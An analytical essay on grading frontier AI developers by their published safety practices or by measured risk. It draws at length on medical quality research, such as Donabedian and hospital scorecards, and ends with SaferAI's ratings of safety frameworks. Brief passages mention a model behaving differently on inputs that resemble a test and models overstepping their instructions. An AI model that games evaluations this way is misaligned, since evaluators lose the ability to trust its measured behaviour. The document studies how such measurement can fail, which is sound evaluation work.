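# Grading frontier AI developers by their safety practices or by measured risk

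## Structure, process and outcome: what a grade can measure

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several outside bodies now grade these companies on safety. Some examine what a company has and does, including its staff, rules, published promises and pre-release checks. They produce a process compliance rating, a grade for having and following recommended practices, whatever the results. Others test the models and the protections around them to produce an estimate of danger, or measured risk. Researchers who grade hospitals and doctors have debated a similar choice since at least the 1960s, and most of their vocabulary applies here.

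Suppose developer A has a long and careful safety policy, a board that can stop a release, a channel for whistleblowers and a team that tests every model. When outsiders send its newest model 100 requests for help with weapons, the model answers 40. Developer B has a three-page policy and no board, and its model answers two.

Suppose developer A scores 90 on safety practices and 30 on risk tests, and developer B scores the reverse. A laboratory choosing a model to use this year would prefer B's. A regulator deciding whom to trust with a model that hasn't been built yet has some reason to prefer A, on the bet that good practices eventually improve results. Both could be wrong. A's documents may describe work that nobody does, and B's low measured risk may come from luck, from engineers who trained the model on the test, or from a model too weak to give anyone a useful answer. Averaging the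 scores doesn't help much either, because equal weights give a tie at 60 and whoever changes the weights decides which developer ranks higher.

### Donabedian's three categories

The usual way of sorting such grades comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian. His 1966 review, *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005), classified the existing methods of judging medical care according to what the assessor looks at.

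*Structure* is the setting: buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how the place is run. The National Quality Forum's *Types of Performance Measures* (2015), a handout from an American body that reviews such measures, gives nursing hours per patient day as an example. *Process* is the care itself, and the handout's example is whether stroke patients receive clot-busting drugs in time. *Outcome* is what happens to the patient. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes as an example the share of patients who die as a result of surgery.

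Structure is the easiest to look up and the least directly connected to what happens to the patient. Donabedian reviewed what studies of general practice had found about structure, and the results were mixed. Doctors with laboratory equipment and an appointment system tended to give better care. Having an X-ray machine in the office made no visible difference, and neither did the doctor's income or membership of professional associations. Hospital accreditation, which inspectors award mainly for meeting organisational standards, appeared to have no independent relation to the quality of care in New York City.

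Hardly anyone disputes that outcomes such as survival matter, but they are hard to use as a measure of care. Many things other than medical care influence them, the relevant result can take decades to appear, and an assessor cannot tell from a high death rate which part of the care went wrong. Donabedian still held that outcomes remain, by and large, "the ultimate validators" of quality. An assessor who looks at process can judge whether doctors apply current medical knowledge, which is often the question, without waiting for long-term results.

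A process measure is only as good as the evidence linking the process to results. Donabedian described care as a chain of events, each a means to the next, and wanted researchers to validate every link. They mostly skipped the middle ones, and he warned that the more links they skipped, the weaker their causal inferences became. The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) has since made such evidence a requirement. Its *Glossary and Acronyms* (2021) includes in the definition of a process measure a scientific basis for believing that the process, done well, makes the desired outcome more likely. Anyone who proposes a process measure to CMS must grade the quantity, quality and consistency of that evidence, whereas for a health outcome measure they need only state a rationale.

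Catumbela, Certal and colleagues (2013), in *Definition of a core set of quality indicators*, a review of measures for HIV care, add that an outcome is also a valid measure of quality only if it depends closely on something the provider can change. Of the 65 indicators they counted, 50 were about process and 15 about outcome, which gives an idea of what graders actually use. Most measures in public reporting are also process measures, according to AHRQ. Graders rely on process measures because they can get the data for them.

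### From a safety board to harm

Grading AI developers requires five categories instead of three, because much of what outsiders can see of a company's process is the company's own description of it. A *stated process* is a practice that a company says it follows or will follow. A *performed process* is one that somebody has shown took place.

| Link | In a hospital | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
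| Structure | Nursing hours per patient day | A safety board with the power to stop a release |
| Stated process | A written protocol for stroke patients | A published promise to test each new model for help with biological weapons |
| Performed process | Stroke patients who got the drug in time | Those tests, on the version that the company actually released |
| Tested behaviour (an intermediate outcome) | Patients whose blood pressure is under control | The share of dangerous biology requests that the model answers |
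| Harm | Deaths after a stroke | People who fall ill from a weapon that someone built with the model's help |

Any of these links can fail. A board may exist, for example, without any rule that obliges managers to bring a release before it. Graders get most of their evidence on the first two links from safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents, has a criterion on whether a company reports its governance structure externally. One company had described three stages (planning, evaluating and mitigating, deciding) and a central review that involves senior decision-makers. It got 25 per cent because it gave too little detail on which bodies do what. That is a fair mark for disclosure, but the company would have got the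 same mark whether it had a strong board that it described vaguely or no board at all.

A company that promises to test its models can still run the tests late, on an earlier version of the model, or for only an afternoon. Donabedian raised a similar problem in medicine when he asked whether an assessor who works from patients' files is rating the record or the care. He cited a hospital whose pathologist had reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65 per cent of the tissue samples from a common operation. The true figure, according to the auditor Paul Lembcke, was between 5 and 8 per cent. Even a careful reading of the reports would not have exposed the error. For such cases, Donabedian proposed that competent judges re-examine the original films and slides. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is the raw test logs.

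Documents still have some value as evidence. One study in Donabedian's review separated faults that might only be poor note-taking from faults that could not be, and hospitals with many of one kind tended to have many of the other. Bad paperwork was therefore a sign of bad care, at least in those hospitals. It is doubtful that the same holds for AI developers, because a doctor's notes in the 1950s were working notes, whereas developers publish safety frameworks knowing that outsiders will score them. CMS defines gaming as exploiting the weaknesses of a measurement system so that performance looks better than it is, and polishing a document is about the easiest way to do that.

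A company can also run every test it promised and then release the model despite bad results, or apply a fix that does not work. Donabedian describes a group of researchers who graded outpatient clinics on only two measures, one of which was the percentage of abnormal findings that nobody followed up. The same measure would be useful for AI developers.

The last link, between tested behaviour and harm, is uncertain because tests can overstate or understate the danger. A model that answers a dangerous question does no damage if the person asking has no laboratory, materials or skill. But tests may miss a danger if their questions look nothing like what a patient attacker would try, or if the model behaves differently on inputs that resemble a test. Doctors too may change their habits when a colleague observes them, and Donabedian counted measuring that effect among the unsolved problems of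 his field.

### Why test results serve as outcomes

Even if outcomes are the ultimate validators, a grade can be based on counting harm only when the harm happens often enough. Surgery can be graded this way because many people have operations and some of them die. The catastrophes that most concern people who grade AI developers, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen, are rare or have never happened, and a count of zero carries very little information.

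Five years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a company is safe. If its yearly chance of causing one is constant, those five years rule out, at the customary 95 per cent level of confidence, only yearly chances above roughly 45 per cent, because a company with a 55 per cent chance of getting through each year has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all five. A company with a yearly chance of 1 per cent, which ought to frighten everyone, would get through five years without a catastrophe about 95 times in 100, and its record would then look the same as that of a perfectly safe company.

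When results come too late or too rarely, medicine can measure intermediate outcomes instead. *Intermediate Clinical Outcome Measures*, an official American list from the eCQI Resource Center, includes poor control of blood sugar in diabetes, control of high blood pressure, and suppression of HIV in the blood. High blood pressure matters to a grader mainly because of the harm it can cause. A test of an AI model also measures an intermediate outcome. Nobody is hurt when a model explains a synthesis route to a tester, but the explanation is one step before the point where someone could be hurt.

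A developer's test results are intermediate outcomes and need validation just as its policies do, even though they look more like hard facts. Donabedian classed intermediate end points as process because they need the same kind of validation, and CMS now requires the same graded evidence for an intermediate outcome as for a process. A developer's test score may well deserve more trust than its policy, but that has to be shown with evidence.

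The tests come in three kinds. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody is pushing it towards harm, such as how often it oversteps its instructions while working unattended on a computer. A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections, such as trained refusals and filters, withstand attacks. A score on one kind of test is a poor guide to the others, and a highly capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a somewhat weaker model with none.

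Safeguard tests largely rely on red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) lists the limits of red-teaming among the factors that can compromise the validity of AI safety assessments. Even with better models, red-teaming can prove that a safeguard has a vulnerability but not that it has none, because a failed attack shows only that those testers did not find one in the time they had.

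### Reliability, validity, risk adjustment and rank correlation

*Reliability* means that the same performance gets the same grade, whoever does the grading, and that different performances get different grades. In one study in Donabedian's review, two physicians sorted cases into optimal and less than optimal care. They agreed on 78 per cent of the cases, and on 92 per cent after discussing their disagreements. Two people sorting the cases by coin toss would agree on about half. Judges can also differ in severity but still produce the same ranking. In another study, one assessor regularly gave lower marks than the other to the same cases, but either assessor's marks alone would have put the hospitals in the same order.

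*Validity* is whether a measure captures what it is meant to. It can conflict with reliability. Detailed checklists make it easier for assessors to agree, but the physicians who had reached 92 per cent refused to use them because they thought rigid criteria would misjudge unusual cases. Anyone who turns "takes safety seriously" into forty yes-or-no items faces the same trade-off.

Adding up the items raises a further question of validity. One team in the review gave clinical records 2 points out of 107, and another gave them 30 out of 100. Donabedian called the choice of weights arbitrary. He also noted that care can be good in most of its parts but disastrous as a whole because of one vital error, which a sum of points hides.

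*Risk adjustment* means correcting results for differences in how hard or dangerous each organisation's cases are. For instance, an American hospital's infection score is the number of infections that occurred divided by the number a statistical model predicts for that hospital. A hypothetical hospital with 12 infections and 15 predicted would score 0.8, while one with 6 infections and 4 predicted would score 1.5, so the first did better despite having twice as many infections. AHRQ cautions that the methods still need improving even for hospitals.

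A deeper problem is that AI developers choose how capable to make their models. The correction, as CMS defines it, is meant to remove influences outside the health system's control, such as how ill a hospital's patients are. A figure corrected for capability is a reasonable measure of how careful a company is, given what it builds, but the wrong measure of how dangerous the company is, because the correction removes the main source of the danger.

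*Rank correlation* is a number from −1 to 1 for how far two rankings agree: 1 for the same order, −1 for the exact reverse, and around 0 for no relation. It suits grades well because it ignores the size of the gaps, and Donabedian had warned against treating the points on a quality scale as equal steps. The common version, Spearman's, takes the difference *d* between each item's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. For *n* items without ties:

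ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Put the two imagined developers at opposite ends of a list of four, with C and D between them:

| Developer | Rank on practices | Rank on tests | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (4 × 15) = 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. This is weak evidence that companies with better practices build worse-behaved models. The rankings agree exactly on C and D, so the whole effect comes from the other two companies. Luck could also have produced it fairly easily. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and 8 of those give a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction, so randomly shuffling the test ranks would produce one that strong a third of the time.

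## Hospital scorecards: recommended care and death rates

Four companies are too few to show whether good practices go with good results, but America has thousands of hospitals. Since 2004, nearly all that treat acute illness have reported how often they give recommended treatments. Researchers can use the hospitals' bills to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to work out how many of their Medicare patients died. Hospitals with better scores have slightly lower death rates for some illnesses but not for others. The link is weak because of flaws in both the scores and the death rates.

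### Heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia

CMS published the treatment figures on a website called Hospital Compare. *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) lists the ten measures that the scheme began with. Five concern heart attacks, including whether patients get aspirin on arrival; two concern heart failure; and three concern pneumonia, including how soon patients get antibiotics. All ten are process measures in Donabedian's sense, and clinical studies support the care they record.

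*Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared the 2004 scores of 3,657 hospitals with their risk-adjusted death rates. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of scores had 6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients within 30 days than hospitals at the 25th percentile, and 12 fewer within a year. The difference was 1 or 2 deaths per 1,000 for heart failure and between 1 and 5 for pneumonia.

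Even if better care explained the whole gap in heart-attack death rates, only about one more patient in 170 would survive the month by switching to the higher-scoring hospital. Many people would switch for that benefit if the hospitals were equally close, but only about half of Medicare patients lived within 30 miles of a high-performing hospital, according to Werner and colleagues.

The Commonwealth Fund's summary of a study by Ashish Jha and others at Harvard, *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance in the Hospital Quality Alliance Measures* (2007), reports that high scores went with 7 to 15 per cent lower odds of death in each of three conditions. This looks like a larger effect than Werner and Bradlow found, mostly because it is given as a relative change in odds rather than a difference in death rates. If 15 patients in 100 die at a low-scoring hospital, 7 per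 cent lower odds means 14.1 deaths per 100 and 15 per cent lower odds means 13.0, a gap of 9 to 20 deaths per 1,000. That is close to the gap Werner and Bradlow found between hospitals that did well on every heart-attack measure and hospitals that did badly on every one.

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley and colleagues, 2006) examined how much of the difference between hospitals' heart-attack death rates the official measures explained. It used 2002–2003 data from 962 hospitals in a national register. Some of the measures were related to deaths within 30 days, and this was very unlikely to be due to chance. Together, however, the measures explained only 6.0 per cent of the variation between hospitals, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. Using the scores to predict each hospital's death rate would give a typical error only about 3 per cent smaller than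 guessing the average every time.

### Surgery

The results for surgery were worse. *Hospital Process Compliance and Surgical Outcomes in Medicare Beneficiaries* (Nicholas, Osborne, Birkmeyer and colleagues, 2010) covered patients who had one of six high-risk operations in 2005 and 2006. The recommended care was antibiotics to prevent wound infection, and blood thinners and compression stockings to prevent clots. The fifth of hospitals that gave this care least often gave it 53.7 per cent of the time on average, and the fifth that gave it most often, 91.4 per cent.

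The odds ratios comparing high-compliance with medium-compliance hospitals were 0.98 for death, 1.01 for infection and 1.04 for clots, where 1 means no difference. The low-compliance hospitals did no worse. The study was large enough to detect a sizeable effect. It covered 325,052 operations, according to *Hospital Compare data may not help surgical patients find hospitals with better outcomes*, an official summary, and the researchers had compliance data for 229,665 of them. The one significant difference was that patients at the most compliant hospitals were 12 per cent less likely to have an unusually long stay.

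Deaths after surgery have many causes, so antibiotics and compression stockings are unlikely to reduce them much. The lack of effect on infections and clots is harder to explain, because the measures are meant to prevent them.

### Why a proven treatment can fail to separate hospitals

Hospitals rarely differ as much as the two groups in a trial, where one group gets the drug and the other does not. Suppose that 15 heart-attack patients in 100 die without a certain drug and that it prevents one in five of those deaths. A trial would find 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. If one hospital gives the drug to 85 per cent of its patients and another to 95 per cent, the difference between them is a tenth of that, or 3 deaths per 1,000. The hospital with the higher score does save more lives with the drug, but other differences between the hospitals can easily hide the effect.

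The problem gets worse as scores approach 100 per cent, which is called a ceiling effect. Out of 70 patients, a hospital that gives the treatment to 97 per cent will miss about two, and one that gives it to 99 per cent will miss about one. An audit of that size can't reliably detect this difference, which hardly matters anyway.

Neither explanation works for the surgical study. Its scores were far below the maximum, and the gap between the bottom and top fifths was almost 38 points. If antibiotics halved the number of infections, the top fifth should have had about a quarter fewer infections than the bottom fifth. The score may have partly measured paperwork. A hospital that scored 54 per cent may have given nearly everyone antibiotics but failed to record it properly, in which case its patients were protected despite the low score.

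Hospitals can also record care without providing much of it. Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital quality measures*, tested five indicators that French hospitals must report, and four of them depend directly on what staff have written in the notes. Two score the completeness of the medical and anaesthetic records. Another measures whether the notes mention a meeting of the cancer team, so a team could earn full marks by meeting for two minutes per patient. The fourth measures whether staff recorded the patient's weight within two days of admission. The fifth, which measures whether heart-attack patients went home with prescriptions for four recommended drugs, is mainly about treatment.

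The researchers compared the indicators, each based on 60 to 80 randomly chosen records per hospital, with deaths relative to the number expected at 30, 60 and 90 days after admission. They had death data for 1,284 hospitals. Most of the associations were indistinguishable from chance. Complete anaesthetic records were only just associated with fewer deaths at 30 days, and the researchers did not correct for having run 15 tests. The result for heart drugs was inconclusive because only 304 hospitals qualified and many of those had very few deaths. The estimate was compatible with anything from 17 per cent fewer deaths to 18 times as many.

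Hospitals can also give recommended care to the wrong patients. MDedge's *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality care* describes a JAMA editorial on clot prevention in which Edwin Livingston argued that very high compliance might mean many patients were getting treatment unlikely to help them. The process measures followed older guidelines that had overestimated the treatment's benefits. If he is right, a hospital whose doctors made exceptions for low-risk patients would have scored lower because they used good judgement.

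### Process scores that did track survival

A process score can also predict a larger gap in deaths than the effect of the treatment would explain. Werner and colleagues compared the gaps in death rates between hospitals with the gaps expected from clinical studies of the treatments. For most of the heart-attack measures, the actual gap in one-year deaths was three times the expected gap. For heart failure, the difference was not significant.

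Their explanation is that the scores reflected other good care that nobody had measured. A hospital that reliably gives aspirin may also have more experienced nurses or faster laboratories. The higher-scoring hospitals may also have had healthier patients in ways that the risk adjustment missed. On either explanation, a low-scoring hospital that starts giving aspirin to everyone should expect only about a third of the apparent benefit. To get the rest, it would also have to improve whatever else the score reflected.

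In the French figures, weighing patients looks like another marker. It was the only one of the five indicators associated with fewer deaths at all three dates. A hospital that recorded the weight of 92.5 per cent of its patients had about 10 per cent fewer deaths at 30 days than one that recorded 62.5 per cent, and about 18 per cent fewer at 60 days. Knowing a patient's weight helps staff to notice malnutrition and set doses, but weighing alone seems unlikely to prevent that many deaths. A ward that weighs people promptly is probably attentive in other ways. Alternatively, some hospitals may weigh fewer patients because more of their patients arrive too ill to stand on a scale.

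The best example of a measure that tracked results comes from cancer surgery. *Hospital-level compliance with the commission on cancer's quality of care measures* (2021) compares hospitals' scores on eight American measures with their patients' survival. Five of the measures had no consistent relation to survival. The two that tracked survival both call for surgeons to remove, and pathologists to examine, at least 15 lymph nodes in stomach cancer and 12 in colon cancer. Patients at hospitals that met the target had a 25 per cent lower risk of death for stomach cancer and a 14 per cent lower risk for colon cancer.

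These two measures may have done better because a high count requires careful work from both the surgeon and the pathologist, and because finding cancer in the nodes is often a reason to give chemotherapy. The stomach measure also left most hospitals room to improve, since only 10.6 per cent met the target. By contrast, 83.4 per cent met the target for a lung-cancer measure that credits hospitals for not starting with surgery in certain patients, and patients at those hospitals had a 7 per cent *higher* risk of death.

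Some of the lymph-node effect may still be an artefact. Pathologists who examine more nodes find cancer in the nodes of more patients, and move those patients into a more advanced stage. If a comparison then adjusts for stage, the hospital's figures would improve even if nobody lived longer, because another hospital would have put some of its very sick patients in a milder category.

### Beijing's hospital grades

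A Chinese public hospital's official grade of A, B or C depends largely on structure, such as its number of beds and doctors and its equipment. A higher grade brings larger subsidies and higher fees. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Variations in the Quality of Care at Large Public Hospitals in Beijing*, used more than 4 million discharge records to compare 27 Grade A hospitals with 12 Grade B hospitals on six outcomes, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

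| Outcome | Grade A | Grade B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after a heart attack | 5.86% | 7.01% |
| Deaths after a stroke | 4.20% | 4.13% |
| Deaths from pneumonia | 7.78% | 7.79% |
| Deaths after heart bypass surgery | 1.96% | 1.87% |
| Complications after a procedure | 11.27% | 11.64% |
| Deaths among patients with complications | 6.43% | 6.36% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but with only 39 hospitals the study could easily have missed a real difference for heart attacks. The gap there is more than 11 deaths per 1,000, which is larger than the one Werner and Bradlow found between higher- and lower-scoring American hospitals. The other five pairs of figures are so close that adding more hospitals would probably not change the conclusion.

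Adjusted heart-attack death rates ranged from 2.37 per cent at the best hospital to 14.48 per cent at the worst, so there were real differences for a good grade to reflect. The grade may not have reflected them because most of these hospitals already had modern equipment and able staff, a ceiling effect for structural measures. Beds and equipment might well have mattered in a comparison that included small rural hospitals.

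### How many patients a comparison needs

Many of these studies use the death rate as the true measure of quality and test the process score against it. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, showed why this relies too heavily on death rates. They imagined two English hospitals, each with 450 heart-attack patients a year, that were identical except for the treatment they gave. They used trials of four kinds of drug, including aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, to estimate that 30 per cent of patients would die if a hospital used none of these drugs and 14 per cent if it used them all as fully as possible.

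Hospital A uses none. Hospital B uses them 31 per cent as much as it could, which lowers its death rate to 25 per cent. How many patients does an assessor need from each hospital to notice? A standard formula, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the customary 5 per cent significance level, is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For deaths they are 0.30 and 0.25, so n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 patients in each hospital. For treatment they are 0 and 0.31, so n = 7.85 × 0.2139 / 0.0961, or about 18. Mant and Hicks's software gave 27, probably because it corrects for small samples. Deaths require so many more patients mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. A 31-point gap in treatment produces only a 5-point gap in deaths, and that smaller gap alone multiplies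 the number of patients needed by nearly forty.

| Hospital B's death rate (A's is 30%) | B's use of the treatments | Patients needed per hospital, comparing deaths | Patients needed per hospital, comparing treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 56% | about 450 (one year) | 12 |
| 25% | 31% | about 1,350 (three years) | 27 |
| 29% | 6% | about 33,000 (73 years) | about 150 (four months) |

The last row matters because one extra death per 100 patients is not trivial. A hospital could have four or five extra deaths a year for decades before the problem showed in its death rate, whereas an audit of prescriptions would find it within months.

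Most of the simplifications in this example make death rates look more useful than they are. Mant and Hicks assumed perfect risk adjustment, treatment effects that simply add together and a very high death rate without treatment. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, only about 11 per cent of untreated patients died. At that rate, a hospital that used every treatment would save about 5 more patients per 100 than a hospital that used none, rather than 16, so death rates would be even less useful for telling hospitals apart.

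Their choice of hospitals, though, favours process measures. A hospital that gave none of these drugs was an extreme case in 1995 and would be unacceptable now. If two hospitals use the treatments 94 and 97 per cent as fully as possible, the same formula requires about 750 patients from each to detect the difference in process, and about 85,000 from each to detect the difference in deaths. Process measures still need far fewer patients, but the hospital with the better score saves only one more life for every 200 patients.

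Mant and Hicks acknowledged a more serious limit. They counted only care with a proven effect on deaths and left out, for example, the skill of the team that responds when a patient's heart stops. If such skills vary widely and matter a lot, an audit of prescriptions will miss differences between good and bad hospitals that death rates might show.

Hoefsmit, Jansen and colleagues (2023) encountered the problem of small numbers in a study of real patients, *The Search for an Outcome Variable That Measures Both Quality and Processes in Cardiac Surgery*. They followed one Amsterdam heart-surgery department through 5,497 operations in just over ten years. Death rates rose and fell, but the researchers could not rule out that all the variation was due to chance. Their quality index, built from items such as waiting times, blood loss and length of stay, did change significantly, but its correlation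 with deaths was very weak (−0.07 at 30 days and −0.12 at 120 days).

### Do high death rates reveal bad care?

Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007), in *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, examined whether hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates reflect their quality of care. They searched 6,456 papers and found 36 studies that had measured both in more than one hospital. Of the 51 comparisons in these studies, 26 linked better care with lower death rates, 16 showed no correlation, and 9 linked better care with higher death rates. Three of the 26 depended on a single unusual hospital.

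Studies of the same illness contradicted each other. For heart attacks, one team found better care in hospitals with low death rates, and another found it in hospitals with high ones. A third found that low-mortality hospitals used aspirin and beta blockers (drugs that slow the heart) more often but clot-dissolving drugs less often.

A tally of this kind doesn't measure the size of an effect, and it counts a study too small to detect a relationship as evidence against one. One of the studies compared six hospitals with high death rates and six with low ones. Given Mant and Hicks's calculations, several of the 16 null results may be real relationships that the researchers had too few patients to detect. The nine reversed results are harder to dismiss, although a weak true relationship and a lot of noise would also produce some of them.

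Pitches and colleagues object in particular to the idea that any difference in death rates left after adjusting for patients' illness and for chance must reflect quality of care. Some hospitals have sicker patients in ways that no database records. Others apply definitions differently, for instance by counting only deaths in hospital instead of all deaths within 30 days. Which hospitals look bad can also depend on the adjustment used. In one study, three of the four hospitals with high mortality stopped being outliers once the researchers adjusted for how many procedures each performed.

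A simulation by Timothy Hofer, cited in the review, estimated how often death rates would identify the right hospitals. He assumed that one hospital in ten gives poor care and that a quarter of the deaths there are preventable, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere. The death rate at a poor hospital would then be about 27 per cent higher than at an otherwise identical good one. Among 1,000 hospitals, 100 would be poor. Flagging hospitals with high death rates would catch 35 of them, along with about 32 acceptable hospitals. Using deaths from pneumonia alone would catch only 10 poor hospitals and wrongly flag about 38 others.

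Moran and Solomon (2010), in *Global quantitative indices reflecting provider process-of-care*, pointed out that the dispute is circular. Critics reject death rates because they do not match the quality of care, and then judge the quality of care by whether it lowers death rates. A weak correlation between the two cannot show which measure is flawed. Trials avoid this circularity because they establish that a treatment works without relying on any ranking of hospitals, but only for treatments that have been tested.

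Comparing patients instead of hospitals produces much stronger correlations, but these are misleading for a different reason. In British heart-attack data, *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators and 30-day mortality for acute myocardial infarction* (2017) reports that patients who got nearly all the recommended care had 0.04 times the odds of dying of those who got none. Mant and Hicks's generous estimate, a fall in mortality from 30 to 14 per cent, is an odds ratio of 0.38. No known set of heart drugs lowers the odds ten times further than that. A more likely explanation is that patients who die within hours don't live long enough to receive most of the recommended care, so missed care is partly a result of early death and not only a cause of it.

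### Hospitals that look harder

Complications are more common than deaths, so comparing hospitals on them takes smaller samples, but hospitals can count only the ones they find. Surveillance bias is the error that arises when those who look harder for harm report more of it. The clearest example is venous thromboembolism, a blood clot that forms in a vein, usually in the leg, and can travel to the lungs and kill. Many of these clots cause no symptoms and show up only on a scan. An official American quality measure counts them after surgery, and a high count makes a hospital look bad.

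*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) compared this measure with hospitals' other quality scores and their use of scans. The study used quality data on 2,838 hospitals and Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical discharges, according to HealthDay's *ACS Surveillance Bias Noted in VTE Measurement*. Hospitals with better quality scores gave preventive treatment more often but had higher risk-adjusted clot rates.

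Differences in scanning explain much of this. MDedge reports 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges at the hospitals that scanned least and 13.5 at those that scanned most. Two hospitals would report these same rates if 15 in every 1,000 patients at each had a clot, but one hospital found a third of the clots and the other found nine tenths. A patient choosing by the published rates would avoid the hospital that checked more carefully.

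The causation could also run the other way, since a hospital whose patients have more clots has more reason to order scans. That probably accounts for part of the gap but is a poor explanation for all of it, because the hospitals with high clot rates also gave more preventive treatment and scored better on other measures. Several studies had found the same bias by the time Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015) asked, in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure*, how many hospitals the measure might be misclassifying.

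*Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (2026) combines earlier studies of patients with severe brain injuries. Doctors found clots in 5.5 per cent of patients where they scanned only those with signs of a clot. A team that scanned everyone on the seventh day found clots in 15.1 per cent, and a team that scanned twice a week found them in 20.7 per cent. Each of the last two figures comes from a single group of patients, so some of the increase may reflect differences between the patients. Routine scanning also finds more clots in the legs without reducing the number that reach the lungs, so it is unclear how much harm the extra clots would have done.

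The surgical compliance study now looks a little less damning. It found no fewer clots at hospitals that did more to prevent them, but if those hospitals also did more scanning, the extra diagnoses could have hidden a real benefit. More scanning would not explain why death rates were also no lower at those hospitals, since deaths are detected without scans.

Better record-keeping can have the same effect as better detection. In Beijing, the recorded complication rate after procedures rose from 6.59 to 14.14 per cent between 2006 and 2010, while deaths among patients with complications fell from 7.08 to 6.11 per cent. The city had been training hospital staff to keep better records since 2005, and staff who start recording minor complications will produce both trends without any change in care. This may explain the figures, though it is also possible that surgery became twice as dangerous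 while the treatment of complications improved.

### Star ratings, report cards and penalties

One way to deal with small numbers of cases is to combine several measures. In *Composite Measures for Rating Hospital Quality with Major Surgery*, Dimick, Staiger and colleagues used Medicare data for 2005 to 2008 to build star ratings for five high-risk operations. Their score for each operation combined the hospital's deaths from that operation, its deaths from related ones and the number of patients it treated. When a hospital had few cases, the score relied less on its deaths from that operation and more on the other information. The bottom 20 per cent of hospitals received one star.

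Borrowing from other outcomes works only if hospitals that do well on one outcome usually do well on others. In Beijing, most of the six adjusted outcomes were unrelated to each other, and no hospital was better than expected, or worse than expected, on all of them. Borrowing may work better between related operations in the same surgical department than between strokes and bypass surgery, but this evidence makes a single star rating for a whole hospital hard to defend.

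Report cards can also compare hospitals more fairly. *Assessing Hospital Surgical Quality* (2025) describes one that matches each patient to ten similar patients at typical hospitals and ten at well-resourced ones, using 200 characteristics that include the operation and the patient's other illnesses. Of the 20 largest hospitals in Pennsylvania, five had significantly more deaths than expected from the matched patients, and two had significantly fewer. The other 13 did not differ significantly from the comparison group, even though they were among the busiest hospitals in the state.

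Medicare has also tied payment to outcomes, by paying less to hospitals with high rates of certain complications. The official rate of these complications fell from 99 to 86 per 1,000 discharges between 2014 and 2017. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality in Traumatically Injured Patients* (2022) reviews research on what happened to patients. One team found that the programme did not reduce deaths within 30 days. Another found the same death rate, 9 per cent, at hospitals that Medicare had penalised and hospitals that it had not. As Mant and Hicks's figures show, death rates are an insensitive measure of a programme aimed at complications, so patients may have benefited in ways that these studies could not detect. But hospitals can also reduce their recorded complications by looking for them less.

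On this evidence, official grades for beds and equipment are the least trustworthy measure, at least among large hospitals that all have plenty of both. Process scores show quickly and cheaply whether patients are getting a proven treatment, but most of them, including most cancer measures, predict survival poorly. The two lymph-node measures were exceptions. Death rates are the only figures here that measure what patients care about most, but comparing hospitals on them requires either thousands of patients or differences so large that an inspector might have noticed them anyway. Comparing complication rates requires fewer patients, but the results are unreliable until someone has checked how hard each hospital looked for complications. Bradley and colleagues concluded that judging a hospital fairly requires several process measures together with outcomes, and none of the later studies gives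 a reason to drop either.

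## Ratings of published safety frameworks and disclosures

A hospital's process score counts the patients who received a treatment. Outsiders can't make a similar count at an AI company because it keeps its test logs and most records of its release decisions private. Several raters therefore grade the practices that companies describe in their published documents. The most detailed rating of this kind comes from SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, which scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 per cent.

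All twelve companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, and had done so. Another six, including Mistral and Zhipu, had made the same promise but published nothing by the time of the study. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published. SaferAI left these eight companies out of the ranking, which is a little unfair to Cohere, since Cohere was ranked only because it had published a framework.

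### From a sentence to a score

SaferAI adapted its criteria from standard risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company would accept and how it would measure that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

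A researcher scores each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A framework that does not address the criterion gets 0, and one that could hardly be improved gets 100. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider").

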